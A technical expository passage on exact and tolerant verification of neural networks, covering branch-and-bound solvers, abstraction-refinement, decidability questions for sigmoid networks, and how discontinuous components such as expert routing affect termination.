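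Wang and colleagues tested their verifier on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. With the better of two splitting rules, it ran out of time on 3, 2 and 0 percent of the properties, compared with 17, 9 and 1 percent for the *Fast and Complete* verifier. The smallest network has 3,172 ReLU neurons, so the number of patterns has 955 digits. Their verifier examined about 208,000 subproblems per property on average. It succeeds because the bounds settle most subproblems long before all neurons have a fixed state, so the finite limit does not matter in practice.

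### Reluplex, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

Several older verifiers rely on the same finite list of patterns. Bunel and colleagues compare them on a small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2. With s = x₁ + x₂, the hidden neurons are a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(−s), and the output is y = −a − b = −|s|. The requirement y > −5 holds because |s| is at most 4.

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) looks for a counterexample by giving every variable a value and repairing violated constraints one by one. It first satisfies the linear constraints and loose bounds on each ReLU, such as requiring a to be at least 0, at least s and at most 4. These conditions allow a = 1 and b = 4, so that y = −5, although no input produces both values. Reluplex then repairs b by setting −s to 4, which forces x₁ = x₂ = −2 and s = −4. This makes a = 1 wrong, since ReLU(−4) = 0. Such repairs may never end,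 so Reluplex splits any neuron it has repaired too often. In the worst case it splits every neuron, which leaves only linear programs. This example has four, and none has a solution with y ≤ −5.

Planet, a solver by Ehlers from the same year, assigns states to neurons directly and checks after each assignment whether a counterexample is still possible. It also uses a tighter relaxation. For a neuron with argument z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, it combines CROWN's upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), with both lower limits, 0 and z. Researchers call this the triangle relaxation because of the shape of the allowed area. In the example it gives a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2, so a + b ≤ 4 and y ≥ −4. This proves the requirement without any split. (Bunel and colleagues print the lower bound as −3, but the input (2, 2) gives y = −4.)

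Both solvers also record which combinations of splits led to a contradiction, so they can skip those combinations elsewhere in the search.

Mixed-integer linear programming represents the state of a neuron by a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. An encoding that Bunel and colleagues take from Tjeng and Tedrake describes the output a of a neuron by four linear inequalities:

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
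- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces a = 0 and z ≤ 0, while setting δ = 1 forces a = z and z ≥ 0. The encoding includes the split constraints, so a solver cannot miss a contradiction. A general-purpose solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. For a single neuron, this allows exactly the triangle from Planet, because the two upper limits on a coincide when δ = (z − l)/(u − l). The solver then fixes one δ after another until it has an exact answer.

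On |x|/2, the solver doesn't need to fix δ, because the relaxed program minimises a − x/2 subject to a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x, and its minimum is already 0. The program uses both lower lines at once, so it succeeds where CROWN with its usual slopes failed.

Bunel and colleagues describe all these methods as branch and bound. Their general algorithm keeps a list of subproblems and tracks two bounds on the minimum output. The upper bound is the lowest output found so far, and the lower bound is the smallest lower bound of any subproblem on the list. The algorithm discards any subproblem that cannot contain an output lower than the best found, and stops when the two bounds differ by at most a chosen ε. If only the sign of the minimum matters, the upper bound can start at 0. The choice of bounding method, splitting rule and search order determines the particular verifier.

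| Verifier | Bounds | Which neuron it splits |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | linear program with a constant upper limit on each ReLU | one that it has repaired too often |
| Planet | linear program with triangles | no ranking |
| Mixed-integer solver | linear program with δ between 0 and 1 | the solver's own rule |
| BaBSR, by Bunel and colleagues | linear program | the one with the largest estimated gain in the lower bound |
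| *Fast and Complete* | bound propagation, then a linear program if stuck | same estimate as BaBSR |
| β-CROWN | bound propagation with multipliers | same estimate, or a refined version |

The framework also includes verifiers that split the input box, such as ReluVal. Bunel and colleagues note that input splitting never creates contradictory subproblems, since half of a box always contains inputs. But a box has infinitely many possible subdivisions, so the limit of 2^N doesn't apply. Bunel and colleagues call ReluVal complete too, but without a finite list of subproblems, it is guaranteed to stop only under the conditions for box refinement, including m ≠ 0.

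### Refining the network instead of the input set

A verifier can also simplify the network and restore the original piece by piece. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons to obtain a smaller network whose output is never below that of the original. They write the requirement as y ≤ c, where y is the network's output, so the margin is c − y. If the smaller network meets the requirement, so does the original. If it doesn't, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the procedure runs through the original network. If the original also violates the requirement on that input, the requirement fails. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the procedure undoes some of the merging and tries again.

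Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they affect the output in the same direction. Elboher and colleagues first split each neuron into up to four copies, dividing its outgoing connections so that each copy affects the output in only one direction. When they merge two neurons that raise the output as they increase, the new neuron receives the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of the two weights on each outgoing one.

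For example, let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) for x in [0, 1]. If we treat the constants 0 and −1/2 like incoming weights and keep the larger one, the merged network is 2·ReLU(x). At x = 1 it returns 2, while the original returns 1.5, its largest value. The outcome depends on the limit c:

- With c = 2.5, the merged network proves the requirement.
- With c = 1.8, the merged network has a counterexample at x = 1, but it is spurious. Separating the neurons again leads to a proof.
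- With c = 1.2, the counterexample at x = 1 is genuine.

Merging is valid only if the values entering the neurons are nonnegative, since a larger weight on a negative value makes the sum smaller. Elboher and colleagues use nonnegativity in an example where the incoming values are ReLU outputs, but they state the general lemma for every input. The lemma can fail in the first hidden layer, where incoming values can be negative. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| merges into 2·ReLU(x), which is at most 0.5 on [−1, 0.25], but the original network returns 1 at x = −1. The verifier would wrongly confirm that |x| ≤ 0.5 on this interval. Shifting the inputs so that their ranges start at zero, and adjusting the constants to match, avoids the error.

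The procedure does all its merging at the start, and each later step separates at least one neuron from a merged group, so finitely many steps are enough to restore the network of copies. That network computes the same function as the original, so none of its counterexamples can be spurious. Elboher and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Copying produces at most 1,200 neurons, and merging as far as possible leaves at most four per layer. If merging leaves 24 neurons, at most 1,176 separations restore the rest. In the runs that finished from this coarsest starting point, the last network had 268.8 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original, including inputs and outputs. The network of copies is about four times as large as the original, so on average the procedure reached an answer long before it had undone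 every merge.

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, add a second way to shrink the network, called freezing. It replaces a neuron with a constant, which is an upper bound on the neuron's value if raising that value raises the output, and a lower bound if raising it lowers the output. Freezing can lose less accuracy than merging. In one example the original output is 5, merging two neurons raises it to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7. However, undoing merges and freezes in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer overestimates the original, and a "holds" verdict for such a network would not prove that the property holds for the original. Their tool therefore keeps a graph of which steps depend on which, and restores neurons only in an order that the graph permits.

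*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) cuts connections instead. Its tool, CNN-Abs, removes the incoming connections of selected neurons and lets each of these neurons take any value within precomputed bounds. It can then delete every earlier neuron that no longer influences the output. This works well for convolutional networks, where each neuron depends on only a few others. In a small example from the paper, the original output is 0 for every x in [−1, 1]. After one cut, the abstract network's output can reach 2. This is enough to prove that the original output stays below 5, but it produces a spurious counterexample to the claim that the original output stays below 1.

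By Lemma 2 in the CNN-Abs paper, such a scheme is sound and complete when the verifier it calls is sound and complete and the refinement reaches the original network after finitely many steps. The exactness therefore comes from the verifier, not from restoring neurons. The scheme also settles problems with m = 0 if it calls an exact verifier based on neuron splitting, but it can run forever on them if the verifier splits boxes instead.

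The scheme can run forever even when m is positive, because the simplified network's worst-case margin may be exactly zero. In the merging example with c = 2, the original network has a margin of 0.5 and the merged network has a margin of 0. Interval arithmetic proves this case in one step, but in general a verifier that splits boxes may never finish on the simplified network, and then the scheme never restores any neurons.

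## Is exact verification decidable for smooth activation functions?

Exact verification of ReLU networks relies on their finite list of affine pieces. Many networks use smooth activation functions instead:

- **Sigmoid:** σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises from 0 to 1.
- **Hyperbolic tangent:** tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, which rises from −1 to 1.
- **GELU:** z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

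None of these curves is straight on any interval. A verifier can still split a neuron by dividing its input range in two and bounding the curve with lines on each part. The bounds tighten as the parts shrink but never become exact, so there is no final split after which a linear program could finish the proof.

Exact bounds matter only when the worst-case margin m is zero. Consider

g(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) on X = [0, 1].

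This margin is never negative and equals zero at x = 0. On a box [0, w], interval arithmetic gives the lower bound 1/2 − σ(w), which is negative for every w > 0, so the loop never finishes.

The earlier undecidability proof uses a weight that encodes the behaviour of an arbitrary program, so it does not settle whether a program can always recognise m = 0 for sigmoid networks with rational weights. The answer depends on the kind of arithmetic the network requires.

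### Networks that need only polynomials

Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide every statement about real numbers that combines polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". His method, quantifier elimination, removes the variables one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. Once no variables remain, the program only has to compare numbers. Tarski's algorithm was extremely slow, and Bollig notes that later ones take doubly exponential time.

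Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, study networks to which this theorem applies directly. A polynomial network has no activation functions. Each layer n multiplies the previous layer's values, coordinate by coordinate, by affine functions of the input z:

x⁽ⁿ⁾ = (W_nᵀz + 1) · x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, starting from x⁽¹⁾ = W₁ᵀz.

The outputs are polynomials in z, so Tarski's method can decide whether some z in X has g(z) < 0, even when m = 0. The method also handles a ReLU network on a Euclidean ball, because the ball's boundary is quadratic and ReLU only requires splitting into two cases.

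The statement that a violation exists needs only "there is" quantifiers. The class ∃R contains every decision problem that a program can translate in polynomial time into a statement of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, x_n that satisfy these polynomial conditions". It includes all of NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes the gap between NP and ∃R as presumably large. Writing out a solution can fail to give a short proof because a few polynomial equations can force the solution to have very many digits. For example, squaring 1/2 ten times in succession gives 2^−1024.

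A problem is ∃R-complete if it belongs to ∃R and every other problem in the class translates into it. One such problem, ETR-INV, is to decide whether a list of equations of the forms x = 1, x + y = z and xy = 1 has a common solution with every variable between 1/2 and 2. A polynomial network of degree 2 can compute xy − 1, because xy = (y + 1)x − x, and it can compute the other two forms because they are linear. Deciding whether some input in a box makes all outputs of such a network zero is therefore ∃R-complete. This is a zero-margin problem, because if g is the largest absolute value among the outputs, the equations have a solution exactly when m = 0.

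### Branch and bound for polynomial networks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't use quantifier elimination in their verifier, VPN. They use branch and bound, with a lower bound that exploits the smoothness of polynomials. On a box with sides [l_i, u_i], VPN replaces g by

g_α(z) = g(z) + α · Σ (z_i − l_i)(z_i − u_i).

Inside the box, every product in the sum is at most zero, so g_α never exceeds g. If α is at least half the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of g's Hessian anywhere in the box, g_α is convex and gradient descent can find its global minimum. VPN computes such an α from interval bounds on the Hessian. For the upper bound, it runs gradient descent on g itself.

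VPN computes α only once per problem, but the bounds still converge because the correction term shrinks with the box. For an n-dimensional box with longest side w, the correction lowers g by at most α·n·w²/4, and VPN always halves the longest side. The argument requires a twice-differentiable g with bounded second derivatives on X, a valid α, and a correct minimum of g_α on each box.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues call the method sound and complete, but convergence to the minimum doesn't determine its sign when m = 0. The polynomial network with one input, one hidden unit and weights 1, −3 and −3 computes

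g(z) = z(1 − 3z)² on [0, 1].

The function g is never negative, and it equals zero at z = 1/3. Its second derivative is 54z − 12, which is lowest at z = 0, so the smallest valid α is 6. On any box with 1/3 in its interior, g_α(1/3) = 6(1/3 − l)(1/3 − u) is negative. Repeated halving never cuts at 1/3, so there is always a box with 1/3 in its interior, and VPN can never prove g ≥ 0. Recomputing α would help here, because g is convex on [0.25, 0.375], where α = 0 is valid and the exact minimum is 0. Tarski's method does not depend on this convexity, but it is far too slow for networks with thousands of inputs.

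### One hidden layer of sigmoids

A substitution turns the margin σ(2x) − σ(x) into a quotient of polynomials. With y = e^−x, the two neurons are 1/(1 + y²) and 1/(1 + y), so

g = y(1 − y) / ((1 + y)(1 + y²)).

As x increases from 0 to 1, y decreases from 1 to 1/e. On this range y(1 − y) is at least zero, which proves the claim that interval refinement could not prove.

Ivanov and colleagues use this substitution in Verisig to show that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer if certain constants are rational. They write all first-layer weights with a common denominator d and set y_j = e^(−x_j/d) for each input x_j. The output of a neuron with bias b is then 1/(1 + e^(−b)·p), where p is a product of integer powers of the y_j. The proof handles negative powers by adding a variable z_j with y_j·z_j = 1. Tarski's theorem requires rational coefficients, so they assume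 that e^b is rational for every bias b, and that e^(α/d) and e^(β/d) are rational for the ends α and β of every input interval.

They call the assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to the parameters can make it hold. However, e^q is irrational for every nonzero rational q, so no network with a nonzero rational bias satisfies it, and neither does the interval [0, 1] in the example. Changing the bias slightly produces a different network, and when m = 0 an arbitrarily small change can make the margin negative.

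For rational parameters, one more step makes the assumption unnecessary. A program can choose a whole number D such that every constant in the problem is a power of t = e^(1/D), then apply quantifier elimination to the variables y_j while treating t as an unknown. This gives a condition on t alone, whose truth can change only at roots of certain polynomials with integer coefficients. By a theorem of Ferdinand von Lindemann, t is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. The program can therefore compute t accurately enough to find the sign of each polynomial at t, and so decide the condition. This works for any box with rational ends and any polynomial requirement on the outputs.

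One hidden layer is already enough to make the problem ∃R-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in ∃R. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, reports this hardness for many common nonlinear activation functions when the question is whether some input in one polytope produces an output in another. For the sigmoid, three neurons can express a reciprocal. Take two inputs a and b, and require that σ(b) = (1 + σ(a))/2. With s = σ(a), it follows that

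- e^a = s/(1 − s) and e^b = (1 + s)/(1 − s)
- e^(a−b) = s/(1 + s), so σ(a − b) = s/(1 + 2s)
- 1 − 2σ(a − b) = 1/(1 + 2s).

The numbers u = 1 + 2σ(a) and v = 1 − 2σ(a − b) therefore satisfy uv = 1, although every formula outside the neurons is linear. Different constants give reciprocals for all u between 1/2 and 2, as ETR-INV requires.

### Deeper networks and Tarski's open problem

In a second hidden layer, the output of one sigmoid goes into the exponent of another. The substitution no longer works, because the same quantity appears both inside and outside an exponential. Exact verification requires deciding statements that combine addition, multiplication, comparison and e^x. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether a program can decide all such statements, and nobody knows the answer.

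*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that a general form of neural network verification is decidable if and only if this problem is. The theorem covers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU(z) = ln(1 + ReLU(z)).

The direction from networks to exponential arithmetic is the easier one, and Ivanov and colleagues had already given it for sigmoids. A neuron y = σ(z) satisfies

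y(1 + e^z) = e^z,

and tanh and NLReLU have similar equations. Together with the linear formulas of each layer, these equations describe the whole network. A program that decides exponential arithmetic could then decide whether any input violates the requirement.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues assume that a perfect verifier exists and use it to decide exponential arithmetic. The verifier accepts only linear conditions and activation functions, so they must build everything else from these:

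1. **Logarithms.** For x ≥ 1, ln(x) = NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x). A query can express σ⁻¹(x) by introducing an unknown a with σ(a) = x. At x = 0.5, the formula gives 0 − 1.099 + 0.405, which is ln(0.5) up to rounding.
2. **Products.** For positive a and b, the product is the number c with ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). Other signs need separate cases.
3. **Exponentials.** The statement y = e^x is the same as x = ln(y).

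Another obstacle is that a verification query asks only whether certain numbers exist, while Tarski's problem also covers statements that alternate between "for all" and "there is". Every statement of exponential arithmetic has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding it. They instead use a result by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). For arithmetic with this function in place of e^x, a program can find the equivalent statement, and deciding this arithmetic would be enough to decide Tarski's problem. Bollig avoids this step by allowing both "for all" and "there is" in the specification language, which gives a simpler proof of a weaker result.

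The paper's abstract names only sigmoid and tanh, but the proof also needs NLReLU to build the logarithm. Isac and colleagues list removing NLReLU as future work. The unknowns in the reduction also range over all real numbers, so it doesn't show that verification on a compact perturbation set is as hard as Tarski's problem. Training sigmoid networks involves the same arithmetic. According to *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023), the training problem is decidable exactly when the existential fragment of real arithmetic with exponentiation is.

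### What Schanuel's conjecture would settle

Even for a single input, comparing a margin with zero can raise an open question about numbers. Suppose X contains only x = 1 and the margin is σ(σ(x)) − q for some fraction q. Since σ(σ(1)) is about 0.675038, a program that computes its digits can find the sign of the margin unless q equals σ(σ(1)) exactly. Wurm raises the same concern about comparing two scores at one input.

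The two numbers can be equal only if e^σ(1) is rational. Lindemann's theorem shows that e^z is irrational when z is a nonzero algebraic number (a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients), but it doesn't apply here because σ(1) = e/(1 + e) isn't algebraic.

Schanuel's conjecture, which dates from the 1960s and is still unproven, would cover this case. It concerns numbers z₁, …, z_n that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. Under the conjecture, the list z₁, …, z_n, e^z₁, …, e^z_n contains at least n numbers that are not related by any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. For 1 and σ(1), the list is 1, σ(1), e and e^σ(1). Since 1 is rational and σ(1) is a ratio of polynomials in e, the two unrelated numbers must be e and e^σ(1). Then e^σ(1) would be irrational,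 so the margin would never be zero and the computation would always end.

Macintyre and Wilkie proved that real arithmetic with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that, under the same condition, exact verification is decidable for sigmoid networks of any depth with rational parameters. Even if the conjecture were proved, the resulting algorithm would be too slow to use.

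The result doesn't extend to every smooth function. Isac and colleagues cite a theorem that adding the exponential function, the sine function and the constants π and ln 2 to real arithmetic makes it undecidable. Neither the equivalence theorem nor the consequence of Schanuel's conjecture covers exact GELU, because Φ is an integral that can't be written as a finite formula using exponentials, logarithms and ordinary arithmetic.

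### A small tolerance brings the problem back to NP

Verification becomes decidable once it allows a tolerance, as delta-complete solvers do. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) determine how hard verification is for a broad class of activation functions.

They define δ-robust verification for a network N, a convex set of inputs and a convex set of unacceptable outputs. The correct answer is

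- **yes** if some input produces an output within distance δ of the unacceptable set
- **no** if every output is more than 2δ away from it.

If the closest output lies between these distances, either answer is allowed. Computer scientists call this a promise problem, because the algorithm may assume that such cases never occur. As with other tolerant methods, a "yes" means only that a violation is possible.

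Theorem 10 of the paper states that this problem is NP-complete, even for networks with at most six neurons per layer, if the activation function ρ meets three conditions:

- ρ is continuous and is not a polynomial.
- At some point, ρ is continuously differentiable with a nonzero derivative.
- A program can compute ρ in polynomial time, and can also compute a Lipschitz constant for ρ on any bounded interval in polynomial time.

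Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and ReLU all qualify. With a tolerance, verifying sigmoid networks is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) confirms that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete without a tolerance.

A rounding argument explains why the problem is in NP. Suppose the inputs form a box with rational endpoints and some input x produces an output within δ of the unacceptable set. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, rounding x to a point of the box at most δ/(4L) away moves the output by at most δ/4. A program then computes the output at the rounded point to within another δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 1.5δ of the unacceptable set. In a "no" case, every computed output is more than 1.75δ away, so the program never accepts wrongly. The rounded point is a short proof because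 the number of digits it needs grows only with the logarithm of L/δ, which does not grow exponentially with depth even if L does.

For the hardness half, Bournez and colleagues start from ReLU networks with four neurons per layer that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They store the machine's tape, a string of zeros and ones, as a number in base 4, using the digit 1 for each zero and 3 for each one. The string 01 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Codes that start with 1 lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 5/6 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous function read the first symbol, which would be impossible with ordinary binary fractions.

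But the perturbation set is a full box, and most of its points aren't valid codes. No continuous function can correct them beforehand, because every continuous map from a convex set into the set of codes is constant. The network therefore uses its fourth coordinate as a flag, which becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero. The unacceptable set can then exclude flagged runs. Adding two neurons per layer is enough to extend the hardness result to the other activation functions, because the tolerance absorbs the approximation error.

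The tolerance doesn't make every related question decidable. No program can decide in general whether a ReLU network with four neurons per layer ever reaches a given set if its output is repeatedly fed back as its input, with no limit on the number of repetitions. The undecidability comes from the unlimited repetition, since each pass through the network has only finitely many affine pieces.

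## What goes wrong when continuity or compactness is missing?

With suitable bounds, splits and selection, refinement reaches an answer whenever the perturbation set X is closed and bounded, the margin function g is continuous, and the worst-case margin m is nonzero. If X or g lacks one of these properties, a true claim may have no finite proof, or splitting may never find a violation of a false claim. Other properties, such as the network having only finitely many possible outputs, can sometimes ensure an answer instead.

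### Sets without a worst input

The function g(x) = e^−x is positive everywhere on X = [0, ∞), but its infimum m is zero and no x attains it. This can't happen when g is continuous and X is compact. The strict claim that g is positive on X is also fragile, because subtracting 0.001 makes g negative for every x above 6.91.

An unbounded set can prevent a proof even when m is well above zero. Consider

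g(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on X = [0, ∞).

This margin is always 1. On a bounded interval the loop finishes, because interval arithmetic lets it discard every piece no longer than 1. On [0, ∞), any finite list of pieces that covers X includes an unbounded one. On that piece, interval arithmetic subtracts one infinite range from another and gets a lower bound of −∞, so the loop runs forever.

A network with bounded outputs can still have no smallest output if its input set is not compact. For example, a sigmoid over all real inputs has the open interval (0, 1) as its reachable output set, so every output is positive but none is the smallest.

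For a network with one input and one sigmoid in the first layer, a verifier can treat the sigmoid's output y as the input and refine over [0, 1], which includes the endpoints 0 and 1 that the sigmoid approaches but never reaches. If the rest of the network is continuous on [0, 1], the minimum there equals the infimum over all real x. With several sigmoids, a "holds" result is still sound, but the method may report violations that no input produces. For example, σ(x) and σ(−x) always add up to 1, but the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] also contains the point (0, 0).

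If X is bounded but not closed, the margin g may approach its infimum only near boundary points that X excludes. On (0, 1], for example, g(x) = x is always positive, but its infimum is 0. Numerical solvers often include the missing boundary points, which is harmless for a non-strict claim if g is continuous there. Zamponi, Incerto and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Inductive Synthesis for Online Mixed-Integer Optimization*, point out that such solvers cannot handle strict inequalities and replace them with non-strict ones.

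### ReLU networks on unbounded polyhedra

If the network uses ReLU and the property function is piecewise affine, X can be any closed polyhedron (a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities), even an unbounded one. This is because neuron splitting reduces the problem to linear programs, and a linear program with a feasible point either attains its minimum or has an objective that decreases without limit.

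The reason is that we can choose finitely many points of a closed polyhedron, and finitely many directions in which it extends to infinity, so that every point of the polyhedron is a weighted average of the chosen points plus some movement in the chosen directions. If g decreases in one of these directions, it has no lower bound. Otherwise, moving in these directions never lowers g, so g attains its minimum at one of the chosen points.

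Both neurons in 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are active on all of [0, ∞), where the formula equals 1, so one linear program proves the claim. For 1 − ReLU(x), the solver finds that g decreases without limit, and any x above 1 is a counterexample.

CROWN, one of the faster bounds, still gives an upper line for a neuron when one end of its input range [l, u] is infinite. The line becomes z − l as u goes to infinity, and the constant u as l goes to minus infinity. If both ends are infinite, no line lies above the ReLU everywhere, so the verifier has to split the neuron before using this bound. The standard mixed-integer encoding needs both l and u to be finite.

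Polynomial networks can be bounded below without attaining a minimum. The polynomial x² + (1 − xy)² is positive everywhere in the plane, but its infimum is zero because it equals 1/n² at x = 1/n and y = n. Tarski's method can still decide claims about this polynomial because it does not require an attained minimum.

### Each answer needs only half of continuity

The two directions of the termination proof use different parts of the definition of continuity. A function g is lower semicontinuous at x if, for every η > 0, all points close enough to x have values above g(x) − η. It is upper semicontinuous at x if, for every η > 0, all points close enough to x have values below g(x) + η. A continuous function is both.

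Proving safety needs lower semicontinuity. The finite-cover proof that m is positive only requires g to stay above g(x)/2 near each point x, but without lower semicontinuity this can fail. For example, let g(0) = 1 and g(x) = x for 0 < x ≤ 1. Then g is positive on [0, 1], but it is not lower semicontinuous at 0, and its infimum is zero.

Finding violations requires upper semicontinuity, which ensures that g is negative throughout some neighborhood of any violation. Suppose g equals −1 at x = 1/3 and 1 everywhere else on [0, 1], so that it is only lower semicontinuous. The loop never finds the violation, because every box longer than a point contains safe inputs and bisection never tests 1/3.

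Where g jumps between two continuous pieces, it is lower semicontinuous if it takes the lower of the two values at the jump, and upper semicontinuous if it takes the higher one. Changing "greater than" to "at least" in a threshold can therefore change which answer a verifier can reach.

The bounds must follow g as well. Let H(z) be 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and consider

g(x) = 0.5 + H(x − 1/3) − H(x − 1/3) on X = [0, 1].

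This margin is constant, but its two step functions jump at 1/3. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1.5] on any box with 1/3 in its interior, however small, so the loop never proves the claim.

Safety proofs need lower bounds that approach at least g(x) on every sequence of boxes shrinking to a point x. If g is positive on X and an exhaustive splitting rule never finished, an infinite sequence of nested, undecided boxes would shrink to some x in X. Their lower bounds would all be negative, contradicting the condition that they approach at least g(x) > 0. Refuting a false claim needs the corresponding condition on the upper bounds and fair selection.

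### Finitely many constant pieces

Some models are discontinuous throughout their input space and still allow exact verification. In a binarised network, each hidden neuron returns 1 if its argument z is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. A network with N such neurons has at most 2^N combinations of hidden values. If the margin depends only on these values, it also takes at most 2^N values, so it has a minimum over X even if X is open or unbounded.

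The verifier only has to determine which combinations occur. The condition for −1 is the strict inequality z < 0, which a linear program can't include directly, so the verifier replaces each such condition with z ≤ −t and maximises t. If X is a closed polyhedron, the combination occurs exactly when some positive t is feasible.

Tree ensembles have the same advantage. A decision tree divides the input space into finitely many regions and returns a constant on each, and an ensemble adds the outputs of several trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, describe a verifier called VoTE that makes its cuts where the trees jump:

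1. VoTE bounds the ensemble's output on the current region and checks the requirement.
2. If the check is inconclusive, VoTE picks a tree it hasn't used yet and divides the region along the boundaries of that tree.
3. It repeats the procedure on each part with the remaining trees.

Once VoTE has used every tree, the output on each remaining region is a single value, so the check is exact. The recursion is never deeper than the number of trees.

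Suppose the margin is the sum of two trees. One returns 2 for x ≤ 1/3 and 0 otherwise, and the other returns −1 for x ≤ 1/3 and 1 otherwise, so the margin is 1 everywhere. Bounding each tree separately on [0, 1] gives [−1, 3], and bisection never tightens these bounds on the box containing 1/3. VoTE cuts at 1/3, gets exactly 1 on both sides, and finishes.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani allow only perturbations strictly between −ε and ε, which matters more for trees than for continuous networks. For example, a tree that assigns one label for x < 1 and another for x ≥ 1 is robust at x₀ = 0 with ε = 1 under their definition, but would not be if the perturbation could equal 1. They also restrict inputs to rational numbers, and a closed, bounded interval of rationals isn't compact. The continuous function |x² − 2| is positive at every rational number in [0, 2], although its infimum there is zero.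 Neither choice affects termination, because VoTE relies on the finite number of pieces.

The finite number has to be known in advance. Zamponi and colleagues build a decision tree as they verify it. The tree sets a controller's yes-or-no decisions, such as the side on which a vehicle passes an obstacle, and a fast solver computes the continuous ones. Their verifier checks whether the tree's decisions leave the solver a feasible problem for every input in a region. If it finds a counterexample, they split the region and assign new decisions. Each check terminates, because Tarski's method can decide it, but the number of splits has no limit.

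Suppose that one choice works only on and below the curve x₂ = x₁² in the unit square, and another works only on and above it. Every input has a valid choice, but finitely many straight cuts can't follow the curve, so some region always contains inputs on both sides, and neither choice works for the whole region. If every input of a compact set had a valid choice that also worked for all nearby inputs, the cover property would guarantee a finite tree.

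Zamponi and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure could refine forever, so they stop it when a region becomes too small or the tree too deep. In their first experiment, the procedure finished with a tree of depth 8. On 1,000 random inputs, the certified tree always left a feasible problem, while an ordinary decision tree failed on 22 inputs and a random forest on 24.

### Which network components jump?

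Fully connected layers, convolutions, max pooling and the usual activation functions are continuous. Hard thresholds and rounding to a fixed number of digits are discontinuous, and two components of large language models can be as well.

The first example is expert routing. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer contains several subnetworks, called experts. A router gives each expert a weight, and the layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that near a boundary where the selection switches, nearly identical inputs can go to very different sets of experts, which makes the layer discontinuous.

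*ReMoE* (2024) gives a formula for the jump. An expert keeps its weight if the weight is at least the k-th largest, and otherwise gets zero. Suppose k = 1 and the experts with weights p and 1 − p return −2 and −4. The layer returns about −1 just above p = 1/2 and about −2 just below it. At exactly 1/2 the weights tie, so the formula keeps both experts and the layer returns −3. If the margin is 2.5 plus this output, it is about 1.5 just above the tie, about 0.5 just below it, and −0.5 at the tie. The tie is then the only violation nearby. Any box of positive width around it also contains points with positive margin, so the box's upper bound can't be negative and the verifier can't use it to detect the violation. A program that always keeps exactly k experts avoids this isolated value, but its output still jumps at p = 1/2.

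*ReMoE* removes the jump by applying ReLU to the router's scores. An expert's weight then reaches zero before the expert switches off, so the output changes continuously. Other methods merge the experts or mix the inputs that each expert receives.

A verifier can also leave the network unchanged and consider each possible set of active experts separately. With 8 experts and k = 2, there are 28 sets for each routing decision. If the experts and the router are continuous, the layer is continuous for any fixed set of experts. If each case includes the ties, its part of X is closed, so the termination theorem applies to it. The verifier then proves the claim for every way of breaking ties between sets of k experts.

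Layer normalisation can also be discontinuous. It subtracts the mean of a list of values and divides by their standard deviation, which is zero when all the values are equal. For two values t and −t, the result is (1, −1) if t is positive and (−1, 1) if t is negative, so no choice of output at t = 0 makes it continuous. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves that the normalised values never exceed √d for a list of length d, so the output is still bounded.

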